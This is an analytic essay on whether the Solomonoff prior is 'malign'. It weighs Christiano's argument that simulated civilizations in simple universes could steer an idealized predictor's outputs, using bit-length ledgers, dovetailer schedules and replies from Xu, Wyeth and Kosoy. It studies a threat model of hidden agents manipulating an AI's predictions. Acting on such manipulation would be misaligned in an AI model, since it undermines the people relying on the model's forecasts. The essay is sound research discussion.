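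Some sub-programs can be described in far fewer bits than they contain. Program number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on a list of all binary strings is 1,000 bits long, but its number takes only about a dozen bits to specify. This doesn't give the dovetailer an advantage, because the universal prior already counts the short program that works out the long one from its number and runs it directly.

The same reasoning applies to chance events. Ord imagines a room with a light that may be on or off in any given minute. A short program can simulate every possible sequence by splitting each simulation in two every minute. After 100 minutes there are 2¹⁰⁰ versions of the room, about 10³⁰, and the program is still the same length. But printing one particular sequence takes 100 bits to specify the version, as many as it takes to write the sequence out.

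### Theories that contain everything

Physicists who propose many universes face a similar problem. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, illustrates it with an extreme case, the string made by writing the binary numbers one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 …

Without the spaces, this string contains every finite sequence of bits, including a complete record of our universe if the record is finite. A tiny program can print the string. But using it to predict anything requires knowing where to look, and writing out the position takes about as many bits as writing out the record. Hutter concludes that a theory like this is "rather a theory of nothing than a theory of everything". A rule could calculate the position from the laws of physics, but it would then be computing the universe itself and wouldn't need the string.

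His remedy is to judge a theory by its own length plus the length of a rule that locates the observer. He estimates that locating someone in our universe takes only 111 bits: 75 to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets and 33 for one person among 7 billion. He estimates that a simple program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits, which is twice the top of Xu's range for a whole universe. Hutter calls these figures rule-of-thumb guesses.

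The dovetailer's locating rule must first pick out our universe from all the others, so it has to contain the program for our universe. The total length is therefore that of an ordinary theory plus a constant, and Hutter's result matches the calculation for read-out rules. The dovetailer will do almost as well as whatever theory physicists eventually find, but only because its locating rule includes that theory.

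### Other ways to divide the weight

One could instead weight each universe by its share of the dovetailer's time. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber adapted Levin search into a dovetailer called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of length ℓ(p) ≤ i bits for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. Each phase starts the programs over, but this only about doubles the total work, because each phase is about twice as long as the one before.

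Under FAST, a program that keeps running gets time in proportion to 2^−ℓ(p), which is also its weight under the universal prior. The speed prior also comes from FAST, but gives later phases less weight. Schmidhuber's 1997 dovetailer instead gives program k a fraction 2^−k of its steps. If the programs are binary strings listed by length, starting with the empty string, program 1,024 is 10 bits long. FAST would give it about 2⁻¹⁰ of the time, and the 1997 schedule would give it 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. Ord's schedule gives all running programs equal time, so each program's share shrinks towards zero as others start.

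In December 2000 someone on the same mailing list asked why FAST should be preferred to a dovetailer that runs all programs up to a certain length for equally long. Schmidhuber (2000) replied that FAST computes each universe as quickly as the fastest program for it, up to a constant factor, while the alternative does not. In its fifth phase, for instance, the alternative would run billions of programs for only 32 steps each. The questioner also noted that the alternative would be faster on a computer that could keep duplicating itself, but Schmidhuber saw no evidence that explaining our world requires such machines. Efficiency is a good reason to use FAST if someone has to run a dovetailer, but it doesn't show how much weight a universe should have.

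Marchal's thought experiments suggest that running time is the wrong measure of what an observer should expect. If a machine scans and destroys someone in Brussels, then rebuilds them in Helsinki a year later, they won't notice the delay. If the machine builds one copy in Washington and another in Moscow, Marchal gives the person an even chance of finding themselves in either city, even if one copy arrives much later. By the same reasoning, a universe's inhabitants shouldn't become less likely because the dovetailer takes longer to reach them. Marchal leaves open which measure over the inhabitants' possible histories is the right one.

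A toy example with two universes shows how much the method matters. Universe A has a 20-bit program and 1,000 inhabitants, and universe B has a 30-bit program and a million inhabitants. When they take turns, A runs on odd-numbered steps and B on even-numbered ones.

| How to divide the weight | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| By naming the program | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| By running time under FAST | 99.9% | 0.1% |
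| By running time, taking turns | 50% | 50% |
| By which one is running at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | 0% | 100% |
| By number of inhabitants | 0.1% | 99.9% |

B gets everything in the fourth row only because powers of two are even, and letting B go first would reverse the result. A full dovetailer is just as arbitrary. On Ord's schedule, step 2²⁰ of the dovetailer is step 501 of program 948, which has no special connection with 2²⁰. A rule that reads the dovetailer at simply described steps would keep jumping between programs, so no civilization could control its output for long. The rule could instead pick the program running at one such step and follow it from then on, but the step number would then be just another short name for that program, which gives the dovetailer no advantage.

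Weighting all programs equally produces the universal prior again if we count padded versions as separate programs. Hutter considers every program up to some maximum length and notes that adding bits after a program's end doesn't change what it does, because the machine never reads them. With a maximum of 100 bits, A's program has about 1,024 times as many padded versions as B's because it leaves room for 10 more bits of padding, so A again gets 99.9%.

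If one counted the inhabitants of all these versions, A and B would be almost equal, at 51% and 49%. This count becomes ambiguous when worlds are endless, because the ratio of two infinite populations depends on the order in which one counts them. The full dovetailer always has this problem, because it runs infinitely many versions of every universe.

These alternatives might matter to someone who thinks a dovetailer is really running and wants to know which universe they are in. Christiano's premise doesn't depend on choosing among them, because the universal prior weights programs by length alone.

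### Whether inhabitants can use the computing power

The agents that Christiano and Xu describe need enormous computing power to simulate other worlds. The LessWrong contributor who estimated that our universe can be described in a few hundred bits assumed that a universe with a similarly short description could give its inhabitants unlimited computing power. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the more computing power inhabitants can use, the longer their universe's description must be. They estimated that the description length of a suitable universe is above 10^(10⁶²).

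The contributor answered that a dovetailer is quite a simple program, even though it runs every program for as many steps as one likes. The commenter replied that the problem was access to computing power, not program length. Running every program causes a more than exponential slowdown, and the agents would have to finish their calculations before the read-out rule samples their world.

The dovetailer does show that a huge amount of computation doesn't need a long description. Life is a better example, because its law is short and a computer built on its endless plane can keep expanding. The commenter is right, however, that the dovetailer's inhabitants can't use all of its computing power. A civilization inside one sub-program has to obey that sub-program's laws and can't use steps from the others. If those laws allow at most 10¹²⁰ operations, Lloyd's estimate for our universe so far, running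 more universes doesn't raise the limit.

Creatures in a computed universe wouldn't notice the slowdown because, as Schmidhuber points out, they live on that universe's local time and can't tell how many steps the computer takes between one moment and the next. But the slowdown would matter to a civilization that built its own dovetailer to look for other worlds. Using FAST, the civilization would need about 2³⁰¹ steps for each step of a 300-bit program. With 10¹²⁰ operations, it would get through only about 10²⁹ steps of that program, far too few to simulate a universe like ours. It could save most of this work by running the right program directly, but it would first have to work out which program that was.

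Schmidhuber also found that a dovetailer running inside another need not be exponentially slower than the outer one. If the inhabitants' universe can be computed quickly enough, their version of FAST is slower only by a constant factor, though that constant may be enormous. Since the universal prior doesn't penalize slow agents either, the commenter's objection applies mainly to worlds that run down or limit the size of computers. The infinite grid in Life does neither, but nobody knows whether civilizations would ever arise there.

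## How much probability mass such universes carry

The last link in the premise is that programs containing evolved agents have enough combined weight to matter. Nobody has calculated that weight. One can add up estimates for the separate links, but the total means little unless one specifies which other programs to compare it with.

### Before and after the data

Most of the universal prior's weight belongs to programs that do nothing interesting. In the census of five-state machines, about 97% halt or loop. A program that prints zeros forever might take 10 bits, and would then have about 10⁷² times the weight of a 250-bit program that computes a universe. Long programs also hold a lot of weight together because there are so many of them, but much of that weight belongs to programs that output noise. For example, a 12-bit program that copies its random input to the output would hold 1/4,096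 of the total.

Data change the comparison. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the rule:

M(next bit | data) = M(data followed by that bit) / M(data).

Programs that contradict the data drop out of both terms, and the rest keep their relative weights. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that every hypothesis consistent with the observations keeps some weight, however little it had at the start.

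One can also think of the prior as drawing first a universe and then a history from it, as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* does. The table applies this to 100,000 bits from a camera, half of them noise that no law predicts. All the figures are invented.

| Program | Length (bits) | Further bits to match the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints zeros forever | 10 | Can't match | None |
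| Copies its random input | 12 | 100,000 | 100,012 |
| Predicts by rules of thumb | 3,000 | 60,000 | 63,000 |
| Computes the camera's world | 1,200 | 50,000 | 51,200 |

Before the data arrive, the copying program has 2¹¹⁸⁸ times the weight of the program that computes the camera's world. Afterwards, the world program has 2¹¹⁸⁰⁰ times the weight of the next most heavily weighted program, and nearly all the probability.

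But data eliminate most inhabited universes too. If a civilization in Life isn't trying to reproduce the data, a program that samples its world will print the wrong bits. The only inhabited universes that can survive a long test are the one the data came from and those whose inhabitants deliberately reproduce the data. Those inhabitants need, among other things, a read-out rule they can control and a reason to reproduce the data. So even if evolved agents had a large share of the prior, they might not have a large share after conditioning.

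In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu argues that specifying an inhabited universe adds relatively little to a program's length after conditioning on data. He estimates that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that fits them must be about a million bytes long. By his estimate, a universe with agents needs only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes. However, the relative weight of two programs depends on the difference between their lengths, not on the ratio. An extra 1,000 bytes divides a program's weight by 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ whether the rest of it takes ten bytes or a million. The megabyte of data therefore helps the agents only if specifying their universe shortens the rest of the program by more than it adds.

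### A ledger in bits

The table sets out the estimates for the separate links in five entries, with an optimistic and a pessimistic case for a Life-like automaton. The optimistic case assumes that replicators arise from random input and that their descendants build civilizations that fill the plane. The pessimistic case assumes that no replicator arises unaided, so the program has to write one into an empty grid, and that the resulting civilization never leaves its planet-sized home.

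| Entry | Optimistic bits | Basis | Pessimistic bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and update loop | 200 | Measured: Whitney's K program, with a small allowance for the loop | 2,500 | Measured: a brainfuck program and its interpreter |
| Start | 10 | Guessed: an instruction to read random input | 10 | Guessed: an instruction to leave the grid empty |
| Rarity of replicators | 6 | Measured: Yin's strictest test, on short runs | 12,300 | Argued: a replicator the size of the metacell's lookup table |
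| Rarity of agents | 10 | Guessed: one in 1,000 laws with replicators | 60 | Guessed: five very hard steps |
| Pointer | 20 | Argued: agents hold most of the plane for good | 230 | Argued: one planet, for 10,000 years |
| Total | 246 | | 15,100 | |

The totals correspond to weights of about 10⁻⁷⁴ and 10⁻⁴⁵⁴⁶, which differ by a factor of about 10⁴⁴⁷¹. Replicators account for 83% of the difference in bits, and the law accounts for most of the rest. The guesses about how often evolution produces agents differ by only 50 bits.

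Even the measured entries in the optimistic run warrant caution, because they rely on K's built-in grid operations and on a test that ignores inheritance. The pessimistic run may assign far too many bits to the replicator. If a 1,000-bit search program could find a replicator capable of evolving, the pessimistic total would fall to 3,800 bits.

Our own universe may set a lower bound on the total weight of programs with evolved agents. Suppose a computer can run our physics, and the laws take 1,000 bits and the starting state 100. Picking out the Earth takes 78 bits by Hutter's figures, and locating the period of human civilization takes another 28, for a total of about 1,200 bits. Programs with evolved agents would then have a weight of at least 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, even if no cellular automaton produced such agents. The gap between the two runs would shrink from 14,854 bits to about 950, which is a factor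 of about 10²⁸⁷.

That limit depends on the guess that the laws take 1,000 bits. With Hutter's guess of 16,000 bits, a universe like ours would take more bits to specify than the pessimistic automaton, so it would set no useful limit. A better estimate of the length of our laws could therefore narrow the range as much as a discovery about replicators in Life.

### Christiano's estimate and a critic's

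Christiano thinks it plausible that, within the part of the prior that does something interesting, agents hold a share "in excess of 1/million or 1/billion", which corresponds to 20 to 30 bits. He calls this share absurdly high. He bases the estimate on the same intuition as his guess that two to four machine states are enough, rather than deriving it from a particular universe.

The optimistic ledger can reproduce the estimate. If every interesting program needs about 200 bits of machinery, those bits cancel out of the comparison. If we also leave out the pointer, the other three entries total 26 bits, a probability of one in 67 million, though 20 of those bits are guesses. The same calculation in the pessimistic run gives more than 12,000 bits.

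The result also depends on what counts as interesting. A binary lambda calculus program that marks the prime numbers takes 176 bits. If a universe with agents took 246 bits on the same machine, the prime program alone would have 2⁷⁰ times the universe's weight. Christiano's range is more plausible if "interesting" means something like "contains a rich world", but then the estimate covers a much smaller part of the prior.

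In a long reply to Christiano, a critic gave a point estimate of 18 bits for agents emerging at all, with a range of 10 to 50, not counting the bits needed to get beyond trivial outputs such as endless zeros. This is similar to Christiano's own range, though slightly more generous. The critic's doubts were about the later steps, such as guessing the read-out rule and deciding to influence it, which added 78 bits in the first version and 63 after a revision. Both sets of numbers are intuitions, so their agreement about the first step isn't independent confirmation.

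The two also disagreed about whether a program could do the agents' job without containing any agents. Christiano argued that the programs for the simplest inhabited universes are much shorter than a program that describes the universal prior inside itself. The critic replied that advanced agents can live only in worlds with room for universal computers, or at least enormous finite ones, so worlds where simple computations arise on their own should be at least as common as worlds where life does.

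In one sense this must be true, since every civilization that builds computers lives in a world that contains them. But those computers exist because of the agents. The reply works only if computers can assemble themselves without life, and random Game of Life fields have produced no more of these computers than replicators. The non-talking heads automaton gives the critic some support because it can host a universal computer but no replicators, though someone has to set up that computer in the starting state.

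### Two programs for one person's observations

The LessWrong contributor who estimated our universe's complexity at a few hundred bits at first expected evolved agents to have little influence, reasoning that there are too many complicated worlds to target and too few simple worlds whose inhabitants could target them. To check this, the contributor compared two kinds of program that reproduce everything one person has observed. One computes our universe and picks out the person. The other computes a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and reproduce the person's observations.

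The contributor assumed that the laws of both universes take a similar number of bits to describe, so those bits nearly cancel. Describing what kind of observer to look for might take under a few thousand bits for a simple computer or, based on the information in functional DNA, about 10⁸ bits for a human. Picking out one observer could also take a very large number of bits. Hutter allowed 33 bits for one person among 7 billion, without counting the many branches of a quantum universe. The contributor points out that listening to a Geiger counter's random clicks for a few years would supply 10⁸ bits of differences between branches.

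Unexpectedly, the second kind of program carried more probability mass in some cases. Its inhabitants care only about people who use the universal prior for important decisions, and picking out one such person takes far fewer bits if there are very few of them. The contributor changed position, with about 85% confidence, but concluded that the result has little practical importance because nobody can compute the prior exactly.

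This comparison assumes that life arises in the other universe, so it doesn't test Christiano's premise. But it does show when the ledger's range would stop mattering. A tenth of a percent of 10⁸ bits is 100,000 bits, more than six times the pessimistic total. If the agents' universe saved that many, it could win even if specifying life there took an extremely large number of bits. If it saved only a few hundred, the outcome would depend on the ledger.

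### Wyeth's obstacles and Kosoy's metacosmology

Wyeth makes a similar comparison in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. He calls the agents' universe Adversaria and asks whether specifying its laws takes more bits than pointing to the people in our universe who make predictions. An ordinary program has to specify that its data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet rather than from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. A program that simulates Adversaria can omit most of that information, because Adversaria's inhabitants target only decision-makers.

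He also argues that the ordinary program can't be much less probable than the agents' program. If intelligent life fills Adversaria, then a description of Adversaria's laws is nearly a description of intelligence. An ordinary program could use it to find intelligent beings in our universe, so its pointer should take few more bits than Adversaria's laws. This would limit the agents' advantage, but it isn't clear that the method works. Adversaria would supply examples of intelligence, but the program would still need a test that recognized very different beings under other laws.

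Wyeth's list of obstacles begins with Christiano's premise. Adversaria must be simple and must evolve intelligent life, probably quickly. The other obstacles concern the agents' motives, computing power and rivals. Even if Adversaria overcomes every obstacle, Wyeth thinks it would have no drastic advantage at the start and its weight would fall over time. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", but gives no number for any obstacle.

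In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes getting such numbers from metacosmology, a hypothetical science. It would study the distribution of simple universes that produce intelligent life, and of the minds and civilizations in them. Nobody could predict the details of any one universe, but Kosoy expects some statistical properties of the collection to be easier to estimate.

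Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any metacosmological argument. Kosoy replied that this only reflects our ignorance of the subject, and suggested that people might change their minds if, for instance, metacosmology explained the exact value of a physical constant as the one simulators prefer and no other theory could explain it.

No such explanation exists, but Yin's survey of Life-like rules, the Busy Beaver census and the exhaustive search for replicators in Avida all measure how often simple systems show a particular behavior. None of them measures how often minds arise. Exact answers are hard to get even for very small systems, since it is still unknown whether hundreds of distinct six-state machines in the Busy Beaver census ever halt. Sampling might get around this, but the samples would have to run long enough for evolution to have an effect.

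### Why we don't live in the simplest inhabited universe

Life's law takes only 18 bits to specify, and known physics appears to take far more. Suppose that laws like Life's readily produce observers, and that observers find themselves in different universes in proportion to the prior's weights. If the optimistic automaton takes 246 bits and our universe takes 1,200, the odds would be about 10²⁸⁷ to one that we would find ourselves in the automaton. We apparently don't, so at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong.

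Simple automata may contain few or no evolved agents. This is plausible because patterns in Conway's Game of Life are fragile and often settle into static or repeating debris. An extra 950 bits for the automaton would make the odds even, and the pessimistic run adds more than 15 times that. This explanation would rule out the optimistic run and leave universes like ours as the best candidates.

Alternatively, automata may contain observers, but too sparsely for them to carry much weight. One civilization for every 10²⁸⁷ places would add the required 950 bits to the pointer, provided civilizations didn't expand. One defender of Christiano's argument favours this kind of explanation, and expects that the simplest inhabited universes are enormous and sparsely populated, while most young civilizations live in denser universes that take slightly more bits to specify. But the defender also thinks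 agents in some sparse universes would eventually reach nearly every place, for instance if their physics allowed very fast travel. Mature civilizations in those universes would still be easy to point to, even though young ones would be rare.

Our physics could also be simpler than it looks. In a story Christiano wrote to illustrate his argument, a civilization discovers that its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. A one-tape machine of that size takes about 287 bits to specify, not far from the optimistic total for an automaton. The choice of machine for running the programs could also close the gap, since one whose basic operations suited quantum mechanics might shorten the program for our laws and lengthen the one for Life.

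The defender adds that we are unlikely to live in the simplest inhabited universe according to any particular language, such as Python. Our universe might be the simplest under a uniquely correct version of the prior, if such a version exists and determines where observers find themselves. But Christiano's premise concerns whichever version someone actually uses. Life could have a large weight under that version even if hardly any observers find themselves on a Life grid.

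Weighting observers this way may be a mistake. A commenter in the same discussion asked why we should expect the simplest universe with intelligent life, rather than the simplest one with black holes or hydrogen atoms. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* denies that any fact determines which observers are more real. On this view, weights express how much someone cares about different worlds, and one could rank worlds by how dramatic they are instead of how simple. The essay's author puts only about 0.1% of the initial weight on mathematical simplicity but, after accounting for how well simple laws have predicted events, still bases about 99% of practical decisions on simple worlds.

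Another difficulty is the measure problem, physicists' name for the ambiguity in counting the inhabitants of infinite universes. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) sets it aside by applying its results directly only to universes with finite volume. An infinite Game of Life grid filled at random would have this problem if it contained any observers.

These explanations affect the premise differently. If the automata are barren, the agents have less weight. The same is true if observers are thinly spread, unless they eventually expand. If our physics is simple, universes like ours gain weight. If the rule for weighting observers is wrong, our location is not evidence about Life. Our apparently complicated physics is therefore evidence against the optimistic run only for someone who accepts weighting observers by simplicity and thinks our laws really are long.

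### What one fertile program would settle

On the existence reading, the claim is true if even one short program produces a universe with agents. There are about 10⁶⁰ strings of 200 bits, so the claim could hold even if nearly all the programs among them produce no agents. But the programs' chances of producing agents aren't independent, since a common obstacle, such as ash (leftover debris) that nothing can cross, could make whole families of them fail together.

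Doubt about whether such a program exists reduces the expected weight by relatively little. If one gives the optimistic run a 1% chance of being right, it contributes 0.01 × 2⁻²⁴⁶, or about 2⁻²⁵³, to the expected weight. That is far more than the pessimistic run could contribute even if it were certain. The expected weight therefore depends almost entirely on the most favourable possibility one takes seriously. The true weight, however, is a fixed number once one has chosen a machine, and it may be close to the pessimistic figure.

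Even after finding a fertile program, we would still not know how much weight its competitors carry. One commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asked how many universes with agents fit into programs up to one length, and how many users of the prior fit into programs up to another. A second commenter argued that a small universe whose agents try to influence a great many larger ones will "run out of room". If agents with a total weight of 2⁻²⁴⁶ divided their efforts equally among 10¹² streams of data, each stream would get only about 2⁻²⁸⁶. They could concentrate on fewer streams, but would then be less likely to pick any particular one.
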